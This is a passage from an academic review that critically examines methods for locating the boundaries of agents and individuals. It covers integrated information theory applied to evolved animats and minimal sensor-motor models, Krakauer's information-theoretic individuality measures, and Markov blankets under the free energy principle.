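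The seven perfect animats without a complex each had two self-connected hidden units. Unlike IIT 3.0, IIT 4.0 scores single units, so it might identify two separate one-unit complexes in an animat that plays as one agent.

The boundary of a complex could change even in a successful animat. In the animat that performed best on Task 4, which had an average Φ of 1.13, the complex contained all three hidden units in some states and only two in others. Neither the animat's body nor its behaviour showed this change.

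### A sensor, a motor and an environment

Albantakis and colleagues did not include the environment among the candidates, so their calculation could not have produced a boundary extending beyond the animat. Aguilera and colleagues made such a boundary possible in a model of three units: a sensor S, a motor M and an environment E. Each unit is +1 (on) or −1 (off). The environment affects the sensor, the sensor affects the motor and the motor affects the environment, each with a strength of 1. Each unit also affects itself with a strength of 0.25.

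One more connection runs from the motor back to the sensor. The researchers varied its strength, J_SM, to change how much the agent influenced its own input. The probability that the sensor will be on next is 1/(1 + e^(−2h)), where h is the sum of each unit's state multiplied by the strength of its connection to the sensor.

If the sensor and motor are both on, the environment affects the sensor's next state as follows:

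| J_SM | Chance that S is on next, with E off | Chance that S is on next, with E on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.99 | more than 0.999 |

With a strong connection from the motor, the sensor hardly responds to the environment. Aguilera and colleagues describe such an agent as practically blind.

Of the candidates, only the agent (SM) and the whole loop (SME) ever had a Φ above 0. The whole loop had the higher Φ when J_SM was small, so the boundary enclosed the environment, and the agent had the higher Φ when J_SM was large. When J_SM was near 1.1, which of the two had the higher Φ depended on the current state of the three units, so the boundary moved back and forth even though the connections stayed the same.

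Aguilera and colleagues propose that this movement is a sign of agency, and measure it with

A = ⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|, where ΔΦ = Φ_SM − Φ_SME.

The angle brackets denote an average over time. If the same candidate always wins, ΔΦ always has the same sign and the two terms cancel. If the winner changes, positive and negative values partly cancel in the second term but not in the first. For a system that spends half its time in each of two states, the measure works like this:

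| ΔΦ in the two states | ⟨\|ΔΦ\|⟩ | \|⟨ΔΦ⟩\| | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the three-unit model, A was above 0 only in a narrow range around J_SM = 1.1.

The measure A does not depend on the order of events. A system whose boundary moved once, halfway through a long run, would have the same A as one whose boundary moved at every step, if their ΔΦ values were the same overall. A high value also does not show that the agent caused the changes, since random noise in any of the three units can move the boundary.

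### An evolved light-seeker

Aguilera and colleagues then gave the agent the task of staying in the light in a world of two squares, one of them lit. At each step, the light has a 1 in 32 chance of changing squares. The environment unit, E, represents the agent's position. The motor influences the position with strength J_c. The position influences the sensor with the same strength, but the sign depends on which square is lit, so the sensor tends to be on in the light and off in the dark.

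The researchers chose 36 values of J_c between 0.1 and 3.5. For each value, they evolved a population of 100 agents for 5,000 generations, adjusting the agent's internal connections to its sensor and motor and how readily each turned on. An agent's fitness was the geometric mean of the time it spent in the light when the left square was lit and when the right square was lit, so an agent that stayed on one side would do badly. The researchers then calculated A for the 20 best agents at each value of J_c, using a run of 10,000 steps.

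Near J_c = 1, most of the best agents had an A above 0. At most other values of J_c, the majority had an A of exactly 0. With strong coupling, a few agents had a high A, but most still had an A of 0.

Aguilera and colleagues suggest that the agent may need a moving boundary at intermediate coupling, where the task is possible but difficult and the agent has to combine noisy readings with its own internal state. When the coupling is weak, the sensor is so noisy that the agent can hardly solve the task. When the coupling is strong, the agent can just react to what it senses. Aguilera and colleagues call this explanation speculation and say it needs more tests.

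The explanation is plausible, but fitness rose with J_c, so the agents that spent the most time in the light were mostly agents whose boundary never moved. A moving boundary is therefore not needed for success at this task. The experiment also doesn't show that a moving boundary helps near J_c = 1. Showing that would require comparing agents with the same coupling to see whether those with a higher A did better.

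### Agents with infinitely many units

A boundary that moves in a three-unit system could be a peculiarity of very small systems. *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (Aguilera and Di Paolo, 2018) studies systems with infinitely many units, divided equally into an agent, A, and an environment, E. Units in the agent influence one another, while units in the environment influence only the agent.

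An infinite system of this kind is easier to analyse than one with 20 units. Because all the units in a region have the same connections, random differences between them cancel out and the researcher only has to follow the average state of each region, m, which lies between −1 and 1:

m_A at the next step = tanh[(J_AA m_A + J_AE m_E) / 2]

m_E at the next step = tanh(J_EA m_A)

J_AA is how strongly the agent influences itself, J_AE is how strongly the environment influences the agent, and J_EA is how strongly the agent influences the environment. The function tanh keeps each average between −1 and 1 and leaves small values almost unchanged.

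If both averages are small, m_E is about J_EA m_A. Substituting this into the first equation shows that each step multiplies m_A by about ½(J_AA + J_AE J_EA). When this factor is below 1, any activity dies away. When it is above 1, the activity grows until it settles at a non-zero level. The change happens at the critical point:

J_AA + J_AE J_EA = 2

The score measures only effects, after an unlimited number of steps instead of one. The minimum partition separates a single unit from the others and replaces its signals with noise at every step. In an infinite system, this weakens the connections infinitesimally but affects infinitely many units, so the total loss can still be finite. Just above the critical point, even a tiny weakening of a connection greatly changes the level where activity settles. The score therefore grows without limit as the system approaches this point.

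Although both scores become infinite, their ratio does not. Just above the critical point, m_A is proportional to the square root of J_AA + J_AE J_EA − 2. A cut in the agent alone weakens J_AA, so the loss is proportional to J_AA. A cut in the whole system does least damage when it separates a unit of the environment. This weakens J_AE, so the loss is proportional to J_AE J_EA. The scores of the agent and the whole therefore stand in the ratio

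J_AA : J_AE J_EA.

J_AA is the strength of the agent's direct influence on itself, and J_AE J_EA is the strength of its influence on itself through the environment. The boundary excludes the environment when the direct influence is stronger.

Aguilera and Di Paolo set J_AE and J_EA to the same value, J_c. The second term is then J_c², and J_AA must be 2 − J_c² at the critical point:

| Coupling J_c | Agent's term, J_AA | Whole's term, J_AE J_EA | Higher score |
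|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.36 | 0.64 | Agent |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither |
| 1.2 | 0.56 | 1.44 | Whole |

The coupling at which the boundary changes, J_c = 1, depends on which effects the measure counts. When Aguilera and Di Paolo score the agent, they include the changes that the cut causes in the environment, whereas IIT counts only effects inside the candidate. Following IIT's rule would divide the agent's term by 1 + J_EA. The agent would still have the higher score at a coupling of 0.8, by 0.76 to 0.64, but the boundary would change at about 0.84, so at 0.9 the two ways of counting would give different boundaries for the same system.

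Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, obtained a similar result for an infinite version of the loop with a sensor, a motor and an environment. J_c is the strength of each connection around the loop, and J_r is that of the connection from the motor back to the sensor. The critical point is where J_c J_r + J_c³ = 2. The two terms are the sensor's influence on itself through the motor alone and through the motor and the environment, respectively.

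At a coupling of 0.8, these terms are 1.49 and 0.51, and the agent has the higher score near the critical point. At 1.2, they are 0.27 and 1.73, and the whole has the higher score unless J_r is well above its critical value.

### Why the environment had to keep running

While scoring the agent, Aguilera and Di Paolo let the environment keep responding to it as usual. They had tried the alternatives in a simpler model, in which every unit influences every other with the same total strength J. The whole system's critical point is J = 1.

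If a candidate contains half of the units and noise averaging 0 replaces the rest, each unit in the candidate gets only half of its usual input. The candidate can't sustain any activity until J reaches 2, so its score becomes infinite at J = 2 instead of J = 1. But the score of the whole system is finite at J = 2, so the procedure would select half of the system over the whole. Any other half would get the same score because the units are all alike, and the boundary would come entirely from the noise the researcher added.

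Freezing the outside units causes a different problem, because the frozen units push the candidate constantly in one direction, which removes the critical point. At J = 1, where the whole system's score is infinite, any smaller candidate scores exactly 0.

Aguilera and Di Paolo present noise as the standard treatment of outside units in IIT. But as they explain in their appendix, IIT 3.0 replaces units outside a mechanism with noise and keeps units outside a candidate system frozen. Freezing is therefore the relevant alternative to noise for drawing a boundary.

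The result for the agent and its environment depends on this choice. At the critical point, J_AA is 2 − J_c², which is less than 2 if there is any coupling. But an agent surrounded by noise needs a J_AA above 2 to sustain its activity. If noise replaced the environment, the agent would score 0 at the critical point, and the whole would have the highest score at a coupling of 0.8 as well as at 1.2. Freezing the environment has the same effect, so the agent has the highest score at 0.8 only if the environment keeps running.

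Letting the environment respond is reasonable because a real agent's surroundings respond to what it does. But the result is then hard to interpret as a sign of independence. At a coupling of 0.8, the agent has the higher score even though its activity would die away without the environment's response. Barandiaran and colleagues would not object to that dependence, since every living thing needs its surroundings, but they would want to know whether the agent does anything to maintain the relationship.

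Aguilera and Di Paolo try to address this with a third model in *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, an agent with two regions. They tuned the regions to keep the agent's integrated information high in five environments with couplings from 0.8 to 1.2. In the tuned agent, each region strengthens its own activity and inhibits the other. The agent's integrated information became infinite at a critical point for every coupling between about −1.21 and 1.21, a much wider range than they had tuned it for. They interpret this as the agent regulating itself to preserve its integration.

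The agent's connections stay the same in every environment, so it does not adjust when the environment changes. The tuning produced an arrangement that happens to tolerate many environments. The researchers also rejected any agent in which one region scored higher than the pair, but they do not report whether the pair scored higher than the whole system with the environment included. The result shows that integration can persist when the surroundings change, but it does not establish where the boundary was during those changes.

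### Judging whether a boundary is right

The boundaries found in these models have depended a great deal on which variables the researchers included. Marshall and colleagues say that their approach needs no prior assumption about where an entity's borders are, because a researcher can add anything to the model and then calculate the boundary. But the yeast model contains only proteins that regulate division, so its boundary could not have enclosed anything else. In the light-seeking model, the unit called the environment (E) is the agent's own position, and no unit represents the light. When the boundary expands to include E, it takes in the agent's position, while the light always remains outside.

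It is also unclear what result would have counted as a mistake. Aguilera and colleagues interpreted the highest score around the sensor and motor as an agent, the highest score around all three units as an agent coupled to its environment, and alternation between the two as an agent opening and closing that coupling. Each interpretation is reasonable, but together they cover every possible outcome. The researchers chose the labels "agent" and "environment" themselves and had no separate way to establish which units belonged to the agent at a given moment.

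The yeast study comes closer to having an independent standard for checking the boundary, because holding proteins fixed is a different procedure from calculating Φ. The animat study has one, since the designer knows which units make up the animat. By that standard, the calculated boundary is always too narrow because it leaves out the sensors and motors.

Recent work on related questions has not supplied the missing test. Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, studied simulated agents that use an internal model of the world to predict what they will observe and to choose actions. They found that measures of integrated information correlated with free energy, a quantity that such agents try to minimise, and that the correlation was stronger for larger models. They applied these measures to the agent's internal model and did not use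 them to identify the agent's boundary.

Cellular automata, grids of simple cells that all follow the same rule, offer a stricter setting because nothing in the rule marks one region as an agent. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) examines all 256 of the simplest one-dimensional rules. It measures synergy, the information that a system and its environment provide only in combination. For some rules, mutual information calculated from observed runs varied a lot with the starting state, while the interventional measure did not. This further supports intervening, but the researchers chose in advance which cell was the system.

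*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) looks for the individuals themselves, using interventions and algorithmic information, which is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces a pattern. As a researcher varies one parameter, individuals appear, split and merge, and a split that persists over a wider range of the parameter counts as stronger. The method therefore gives degrees of individuality, whereas exclusion would select only one candidate. Because the method doesn't use integrated information, its results cannot confirm an IIT boundary, but researchers could compare the two methods on the same automata.

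Marshall and colleagues propose a better test for living things, which is to model a whole yeast cell, with its membrane and some of its surroundings, and see whether the calculation puts the right components inside the boundary. They say that success would be strong evidence for the approach. However, they suggest that the membrane might be a helpful background condition and not part of the system. If they would accept either result for the membrane, the test needs another component whose inclusion or exclusion they would agree in advance to count as an error.

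## Boundaries drawn from observed statistics

Some researchers have tried to draw boundaries without a transition table, using only a record of how a system behaves when nobody interferes with it. Krakauer and colleagues look for sets of parts whose past predicts their future. Karl Friston and others look for a statistical barrier between an inside and an outside. Such records can't always show which part affects which, but they are much easier to obtain than a transition table.

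### Individuals that carry information forward

Krakauer and colleagues define an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. They imagine visitors to another planet who have to find the living individuals there from measurements alone, with little idea of what kind of life to expect. The visitors could divide everything they measure into a candidate system, S, and its environment, E, and then work out how well the present states of both predict the system's next state, S′. They could split this total in two ways:

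I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(S′; E | S) is what E reveals about S′ to someone who already knows S. The first line credits the system with everything its own past can predict and leaves the rest to the environment. The second line gives the environment the first claim. Krakauer and colleagues take three measures from these lines:

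- Organismal individuality, A* = I(S′; S), is how much the system's present state reveals about its next state.
- Colonial individuality, A = I(S′; S | E), is how much it reveals beyond what the environment already reveals.
- Environmental determination, nC = I(S′; E | S), is how much the environment reveals beyond what the system reveals. It picks out driven forms, such as a vortex that a temperature gradient produces in a fluid.

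The measures overlap. Some information about S′ comes only from the system (U_S) and some only from the environment (U_E). Some is shared, so that either source would provide it (R), and some is complementary, so that only the two together provide it (C). Then A* = U_S + R, A = U_S + C and nC = U_E + C, which gives the identity

A* − A = R − C.

Researchers disagree about how to calculate the four portions, but they can calculate A* − A without resolving that disagreement. Krakauer and colleagues interpret A* − A as nature versus nurture, meaning the information the system already has about its environment minus the information it has to get through continuing interaction.

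Four simple cases show how far the measures can diverge. In each of them S is a single unit that is on half the time:

| What S does at each step | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its state, while E is unrelated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies E, which changes at random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flips if E is on, while E changes at random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps its state, while E always matches it | 1 | 0 | 0 |

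In the last case, A* is one bit and A is zero. The record would be the same if S were copying E, so nobody could choose between the two measures from observations alone.

Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, follow the rule that A suits cases where the environment drives the agent and A* suits cases where the agent drives the environment. They applied the measures to artificial agents that learn by trial and error, and took the boundary between agent and environment as given. A researcher who is still looking for that boundary can't use the rule, because she doesn't yet know whether the agent drives the environment or the reverse.

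A* can also be high for a system that has no influence on itself. In one of Krakauer and colleagues' simulations, the environment is a unit that keeps its state about 98 times in 100. In the extreme case where S always copies the environment one step late, S has an A* of 0.87 bits, an A of 0 and an nC of 0.13. Its A* is high because the environment rarely changes. Krakauer and colleagues interpret a high A* with a low A and nC as a sign that the system has internalised its environment. But if a researcher set S by tossing a coin, S would copy the environment at the next step and keep no trace of the result.

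### Growing a boundary one variable at a time

To look for a boundary, Krakauer and colleagues start with a small system and move variables into it from the environment. If individuality rises and environmental determination falls, the researcher has grounds for thinking that the new variable belongs to the individual. If the information does not rise, she has included it needlessly. When she moves a variable D into the system and leaves W as the rest of the environment, environmental determination becomes

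nC_new = nC − I(S′; D | S) + I(D′; W | S, D, S′).

The first change removes D's influence on the system, because that influence is now internal. The second adds W's influence on D, which now counts as external.

A* and A never fall when the system grows. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that finding precise boundaries would require a penalty for size. In a 2014 version of the paper, they set out to extract the boundaries with an algorithm, but in the 2020 version they say that finding the best partition is not their aim.

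A unit that does almost nothing makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose a bit keeps its state 99 times in 100 and otherwise flips. Its A* is 1 − 0.08, or 0.92 bits. A second bit of the same kind, with no connection to the first, brings the total to 1.84. The table compares these two bits with a pair that copy each other, making an error one time in a hundred:

| | Independent bits | Bits that copy each other |
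|---|---|---|
| A* of one bit | 0.92 | 0 |
| A* of both bits | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| nC of one bit | 0 | 0.92 |
| nC of both bits | 0 | 0 |
| A* of both, minus the A* of each | 0 | 1.84 |

If the researcher looked only at A*, she would merge the independent bits. Requiring nC to fall prevents this, since nC is already 0. But the requirement no longer prevents a merger if one bit influences the other even slightly. Suppose the first bit flips 1% of the time when the second is off and 2% of the time when the second is on. The first bit now has an nC of 0.001. Including the second bit reduces nC to 0 and raises A* from 0.89 to 1.81, so the procedure merges two bits that hardly affect each other.

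A fixed penalty for each variable would not solve the problem. Each independent bit adds 0.92 bits, so a penalty below that would let both bits in, and a penalty above it would keep both out. A penalty that rises with every addition could stop the system growing after one bit, but then the researcher would in effect be choosing its size.

The last row of the table adds the comparison between the whole and its parts that the procedure lacks. The independent bits score 0 together, while the bits that copy each other score 1.84. The pair with the very weak influence scores 0.001, and its φ_s is exactly 0 because the first bit sends nothing back to the second.

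An integration condition prevents the two bits from being grouped as one individual, but each bit can still count as an individual by itself. Under the IIT 4.0 formulas, each independent bit has a φ_s of 0.98 and is a complex on its own, although it only maintains its state. The revision by Mayner and colleagues lowers this score to 0.014.

The time step matters here too. If one step covers 100 updates, the bit's A* falls from 0.92 to 0.01. Krakauer and colleagues recognise that no one is likely to know the right variables and time scale in advance. They expect the search for individuals to reveal both, but leave the algorithm for that search to future work.

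### Closure and integration in evolved agents

Independent bits are an artificial case, but closure and integration may also differ in agents that perform a task. Larissa Albantakis compared the two measures in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*. The agents had to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. In the easiest version, the symbols always had the same meaning. The other two versions used two and four symbols whose meanings changed from trial to trial, so it helped to learn and remember them.

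Albantakis ran 50 evolutionary simulations for each version and took one agent from the last generation of each simulation. The agents had at most four hidden units, and their wiring evolved along with their behaviour. She analysed the 97 agents that completed every training path: 50 from the easiest version, 31 from the version with two changing symbols and 16 from the one with four. Some of these successful agents had hidden units that affected one another in loops, while others passed signals between units in only one direction.

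She calculated closure from the agents' recorded activity, using the sensors as a proxy for the environment. One closure measure, the flow of information from outside, corresponds to nC, and the other corresponds to A* − A. She measured integration with the Φ of IIT 3.0, which is 0 unless at least two hidden units form a loop. Neither closure measure was clearly correlated with Φ.

Albantakis's results for A help explain why measures of this kind can miss differences in wiring. When the last four sensor readings were taken into account, A was close to 0 in the easiest version of the task and about 1 bit in the other two, and it varied little among agents that performed the same task. That bit probably records which of the two symbols means "left". The measure therefore reflected what the task required, regardless of how an agent's network met that requirement. When she calculated a version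 of A by setting the units to each possible state, its value differed substantially among agents that performed the same task.

The bit of memory also raises a problem for the definition. It came in through the sensors, so A might fall to 0 if the researcher looked further back in time. Albantakis thinks memory should still count, since an agent with memory depends less on its current surroundings.

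The lack of correlation does not show which measure gives the right boundary. Albantakis calculated closure for the hidden units and motors together, but the search for the highest Φ covered only sets of hidden units, so the two measures often applied to different sets. She also did not use closure to compare rival boundaries. She points out that several independent modules could have the same closure as one unified system, which is the same problem as in the example of the two bits.

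### Patterns that move and exchange their material

Every candidate so far has been a fixed set of units, which suits organisms poorly because they move and replace their material. Krakauer and colleagues relate their work to a 2016 proposal by Martin Biehl, Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani, who looked instead for "integrated spatiotemporal patterns". A pattern here is a particular set of states at particular places and times, so it can occupy different units at each step.

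A pattern is integrated if it is more probable than its parts would make it if they were independent, however one divides it. For a pattern x and a division of it into parts x₁, x₂ and so on, the test is

log₂ [ p(x) / (p(x₁) × p(x₂) × …) ] > 0,

and the pattern has to pass for every division.

In a row of cells where each cell copies its left-hand neighbour at every step, and the first turns on at random one time in ten, an "on" state travels along the row. The pattern "cell 1 on, then cell 2 on, then cell 3 on" has a probability of 0.1, because the second and third events always follow from the first. If the pattern is divided into two parts, each has a probability of 0.1 and their product is 0.01, so the score is log₂(0.1/0.01), or 3.32. A division into three parts gives 6.64. The pattern is therefore integrated. "Cell 1 on at three steps in a row" has a probability of 0.001, exactly what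 independence would give, so it scores 0, and the method identifies the travelling state rather than the cell.

The test also separates the two independent bits, since dividing their joint history between them gives a score of 0. But it leaves far too many candidates. If one of those bits is on now and still on at the next step, the two states form an integrated pattern with a score of 0.99. If the bit is on now and on again 100 steps later, those two states also form an integrated pattern, with a score of 0.18, even though it leaves out everything in between. The researcher would need a further rule, such as exclusion, to choose among overlapping patterns. She would also need some account of action, because neither the bit nor the state that travels along the row is an agent.

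### Markov blankets as boundaries

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes an inside and an outside statistically independent once someone knows its state:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket to identify which variables matter for predicting some chosen variables. Anyone who knows the blanket's values can ignore all other variables when making that prediction. In a diagram of influences with no loops, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects.

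Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, gives Markov blankets a much larger role, as the boundaries between things and their surroundings. His blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. A cell's membrane is a standard example. According to his free energy principle, a system with such a blanket behaves as if its internal states were inferring what is outside.

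This boundary has a clear advantage over a complex because it includes the sensors and motors as the agent's own edge, while a complex usually leaves them out. But Friston requires more than a mathematical blanket. Albantakis notes that the sensors and motors of her evolved agents form a Markov blanket in the traditional sense but do not meet his requirements, because the agents do not organise themselves.

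Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2020) that this use confuses a modelling device with a physical boundary. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a model and help someone make inferences with it, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. Without further philosophical assumptions, finding a Pearl blanket does not establish that there is a Friston blanket.

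Light affects a person's retina, the retina affects the optic nerve, and the nerve affects the brain. In a simple model of this chain, the retina is a Markov blanket between the light and everything further in, and the nerve is another between the brain and everything further out. A more detailed model would contain many more. The definition of a Markov blanket doesn't determine which of them is the person's boundary.

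The independent bits lead to the same conclusion. Each bit is independent of everything else, so it needs no blanket, and neither does the pair. The condition therefore permits a boundary around either bit alone or around the pair.

### Why an interface does not guarantee a blanket

Friston's argument also depends on a connection between how a system is wired and how its states correlate. Even if the inside and the outside affect each other only through sensory and active states, those states do not in general form a Markov blanket.

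Suppose the outside is a unit that keeps its state nine times in ten. A sensor copies the outside, an inner unit copies the sensor, and each makes an error one time in ten. There is no direct link between outside and inside. If the sensor is now on, the inner unit should be equally likely to be on whatever the outside is doing. In fact the probabilities are:

| Present state of the outside, with the sensor on | Chance that the inner unit is on |
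|---|---|
| On | 75% |
| Off | 50% |

The inner unit copied the sensor's previous state, which carried information about the outside that the sensor's present state does not fully preserve.

The reverse can happen too. Take three continuous quantities, each subject to independent noise of the same strength:

dy/dt = −y + noise

db/dt = y − b + noise

dx/dt = b + cy − x + noise

Here y is outside, x is inside, b is between them, and c is the strength of a direct link from outside to inside. If c is 0, there is no direct link, but x and y have a correlation of about −0.04 for any given value of b, so b is not a Markov blanket. If c is 1/8, that correlation is exactly 0, so b is a perfect Markov blanket even though the outside acts directly on the inside.

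Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai had already shown that neither condition implies the other. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, then studied how often a system meets all the requirements. They chose linear systems with weak connections, the simplest that can show the behavior the principle requires. Besides an interface and a blanket, the principle requires that "solenoidal" flows, which circulate through a system's states and keep it away from equilibrium, do not link the inside to the outside.

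Aguilera and colleagues found that the blanket and the limits on circulation hold only in a very narrow range of cases, which lack the asymmetries between perception and action that living systems normally have. Symmetry helps in the three-part chain, where b would be an exact blanket if there were no direct link and each neighbour affected the other equally strongly. But an organism doesn't usually affect its surroundings the way they affect it, and Barandiaran and colleagues make one such asymmetry a condition of agency.

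They also dispute the step from a blanket to inference. That step treats the average rate of change of a system's states, given the blanket's state, as a guide to how the system's average state changes over time. The two can differ because the blanket's present state leaves out the history that brought the system there. This objection would hold even if every agent had a perfect blanket, but it concerns what Friston says happens inside the boundary, not where he puts it.

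The study covers only linear systems with weak connections. Aguilera and colleagues expect stronger and nonlinear connections to make the separation harder, but they do not prove it.

### The reply from histories

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that these derivations are largely correct and that the usual version of the principle is unsuitable for certain simple systems. He denies that this is fatal, and conjectures that the principle would apply broadly again if researchers applied it to paths, or whole histories, instead of states at one moment.

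In the sensor example, the interface is a blanket between the paths, or histories, of the inner unit and the outside, although it is not a blanket between their present states. Someone who knows the sensor's whole history knows exactly what the inner unit had to copy. Given that history, the outside provides no further information about the inner unit, whose remaining variation comes from its own copying errors.

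This does not work for every interface. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, give general equations in which a boundary variable can respond to the inside and the outside at once. Even the boundary's complete history may then fail to separate them. Suppose a boundary unit turns on whenever exactly one of the inside and the outside was on. The boundary's history and the state of the inside together determine the state of the outside. The problem does not arise if the boundary consists of sensory variables that do not respond to the inside and active variables that do not respond to the outside.

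With that restriction, using histories preserves the blanket, but it also makes blankets very easy to find. Beck and Ramstead say that every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment. They conclude that a blanket indicates one possible way to divide a system in two "and nothing else".

Earlier work on the free energy principle often also required a thing's blanket to stay attached to the same elements. Beck and Ramstead consider this both too strict and too loose. The requirement excludes a flame moving along a fuse, because the burning material keeps changing. It also includes any segment of the fuse, whether or not anything is happening there.

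### Finding blankets in data

Beck and Ramstead propose simplicity as the missing rule. Among the many possible blankets, they look for the division that gives the simplest adequate description of the whole system's behaviour. Finding blankets is a hard computational problem even when they stay still, so their algorithm does not list them all. It fits a model that already has an inside, a boundary and an outside:

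1. Summarise each of the three regions with a few large-scale variables. The inside and the outside can affect each other only through the boundary.
2. Label every observed element as inside, boundary or outside. Each element's behaviour depends only on the variables for its own region.
3. Let the labels change over time, but do not let an element pass directly between inside and outside.
4. Estimate the labels from the large-scale variables, re-estimate the variables from the labels, update the model and repeat.
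5. Run the procedure at least ten times from the beginning. Keep the result with the highest score on a measure that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity.

They tested it on four simulations. The first was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end sends a ball out at the other. An older method, which uses the forces between the balls and a fixed blanket, always found one object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often produced one of these two divisions:

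| | Inside | Boundary | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common result | The moving balls, on either side | Balls that briefly move fast in a collision | The balls that are nearly still |
| Second most common result | The moving balls on one side | The balls that are nearly still | The moving balls on the other side |

Both are natural ways to see the toy, as Beck and Ramstead point out, but the two put the boundary in different places. In the first, no ball belongs to the boundary most of the time. The score can rank the two divisions as descriptions, but a small difference in how concisely they describe the motion seems a weak reason to say that only one contains a real object.

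The burning fuse is a better demonstration of what the method can do. Beck and Ramstead trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames, using the temperature, fuel and oxygen supply at points along the fuse. The algorithm usually labelled the flame as the inside, its front and back edges as the boundary, and the burnt and unburnt fuse as the outside. The labels moved with the flame and disappeared when it went out. Some runs instead labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but they scored lower.

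In the third test, the algorithm observed a single point moving chaotically around the two regions of the Lorenz attractor. It labelled the point "object" in one region, "environment" in the other and "boundary" in between. Beck and Ramstead suggest reading this as a single object that changes phase. The labels can therefore mark two periods in one object's history, which is a problem for using them to separate an agent from its surroundings.

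The same thing seems to happen in the last test, a simulation of particles that gather into something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects and the algorithm found five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. Two of these are stages of the membrane and two are stages of the nucleus. The result usefully describes how the cell forms, but it does not give the number of things present at any one time, and none of the five is the whole cell.

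For Beck and Ramstead, a good label helps to predict and summarise what will happen, and they do not claim that the labelled objects have any special metaphysical status. They also wanted divisions that largely agree with human intuition, so the agreement in these examples is a check on whether the method is useful, not independent evidence that it finds real boundaries. The method finds objects in general, including a flame and a swinging ball, so a researcher would still need separate grounds for calling an object an agent.

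On this account, two objects are of the same type if the histories of their blankets have the same statistics, however different their internal workings. One could contain a network full of loops and the other a network that passes signals in only one direction. Integrated information could be high in the first and would be 0 in the second, but a method that depends only on behaviour at the boundary could not tell them apart.

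The two approaches may still be connected mathematically. Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, derives the probabilities of causes and effects in IIT 3.0 from maximum caliber, a principle for choosing the least committal distribution over histories that fits what one knows. Beck and Ramstead use the same principle to define types of object. But assigning probabilities in the same way does not give the two approaches the same boundary, because IIT selects the most integrated set of units, while Beck and Ramstead's approach selects the simplest description of the whole.

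## One agent, several, or agents within agents

A Markov blanket can lie inside a larger one, as a cell's membrane lies inside a body, so Markov blankets allow agents within agents. Integrated information theory rules out such nesting because, under its exclusion postulate, a set of units that overlaps a higher-scoring set is not a whole, however integrated it is. If wholes are agents, a neuron cannot be an agent while the brain it belongs to is one, and a company cannot be an agent if its employees' brains score higher.

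### Why only one candidate should count

Defenders of exclusion start from the claim that an experience is definite. As Barrett and colleagues explain the axiom, if an experience exists, no other experience with slightly more or less content exists at the same time. Someone who sees a red book on a blue table does not also have a separate experience of just the book. Barrett and colleagues concede that this axiom, unlike the theory's others, is not obvious from introspection, but consider it a reasonable assumption. Introspection could hardly settle the matter, because a larger subject would have no way of noticing a smaller one inside it.

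Defenders also argue against counting the same causes twice, as *Only what exists can cause* does about grains. In the earlier example, A and B score 0.17 together and 0.13 with C. If both sets were treated as wholes, A's influence on B would be part of both, and anything it brought about would have two causes where one is enough.

Even if experience is definite, it does not follow that, among overlapping systems, the one with the most integrated information should count as conscious. Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, finds the relation between the axiom and the rule unclear. A rule that always selected the smallest integrated system would also give definite answers. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, considers rules of that kind and rejects them because they can't explain how a child's consciousness grows. As the brain developed, the original smallest system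 would usually remain inside it, the same size as before.

A better argument for exclusion comes from near-duplicates. A cloud without one of its water molecules is still a cloud, and Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap*, points out that the same is true of most proposed physical bases of consciousness. If a network of neurons is conscious, the same network without any one of its neurons should be too, so a single brain would contain an enormous number of subjects. Exclusion avoids this by allowing only one of the overlapping networks to be conscious.

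### Whether these reasons apply to agents

The axiom is about experience, and Tononi and Koch (2015) describe the whole theory as starting from experience. Someone who wants to find agents can't start there without assuming that agents have experiences. The axiom also has no obvious equivalent for action. When a director signs a contract for her company, both she and the company act, and nobody has to decide which of them really did it.

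The three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for agency do not rule out agents within agents either. A bacterium swimming towards food meets them. A white blood cell chasing that bacterium seems to meet them for much the same reasons, and so does the person whose body contains the cell.

We shouldn't add up the influence of overlapping systems, because that could count the same cause twice. But each system can still have influence, just as a hand and the body it belongs to each have a weight, even though the body's weight already includes the hand's. Two causes compete when either would have been enough alone, as when two stones hit a window together. The director and her company don't compete in this way, because the company acts through her.

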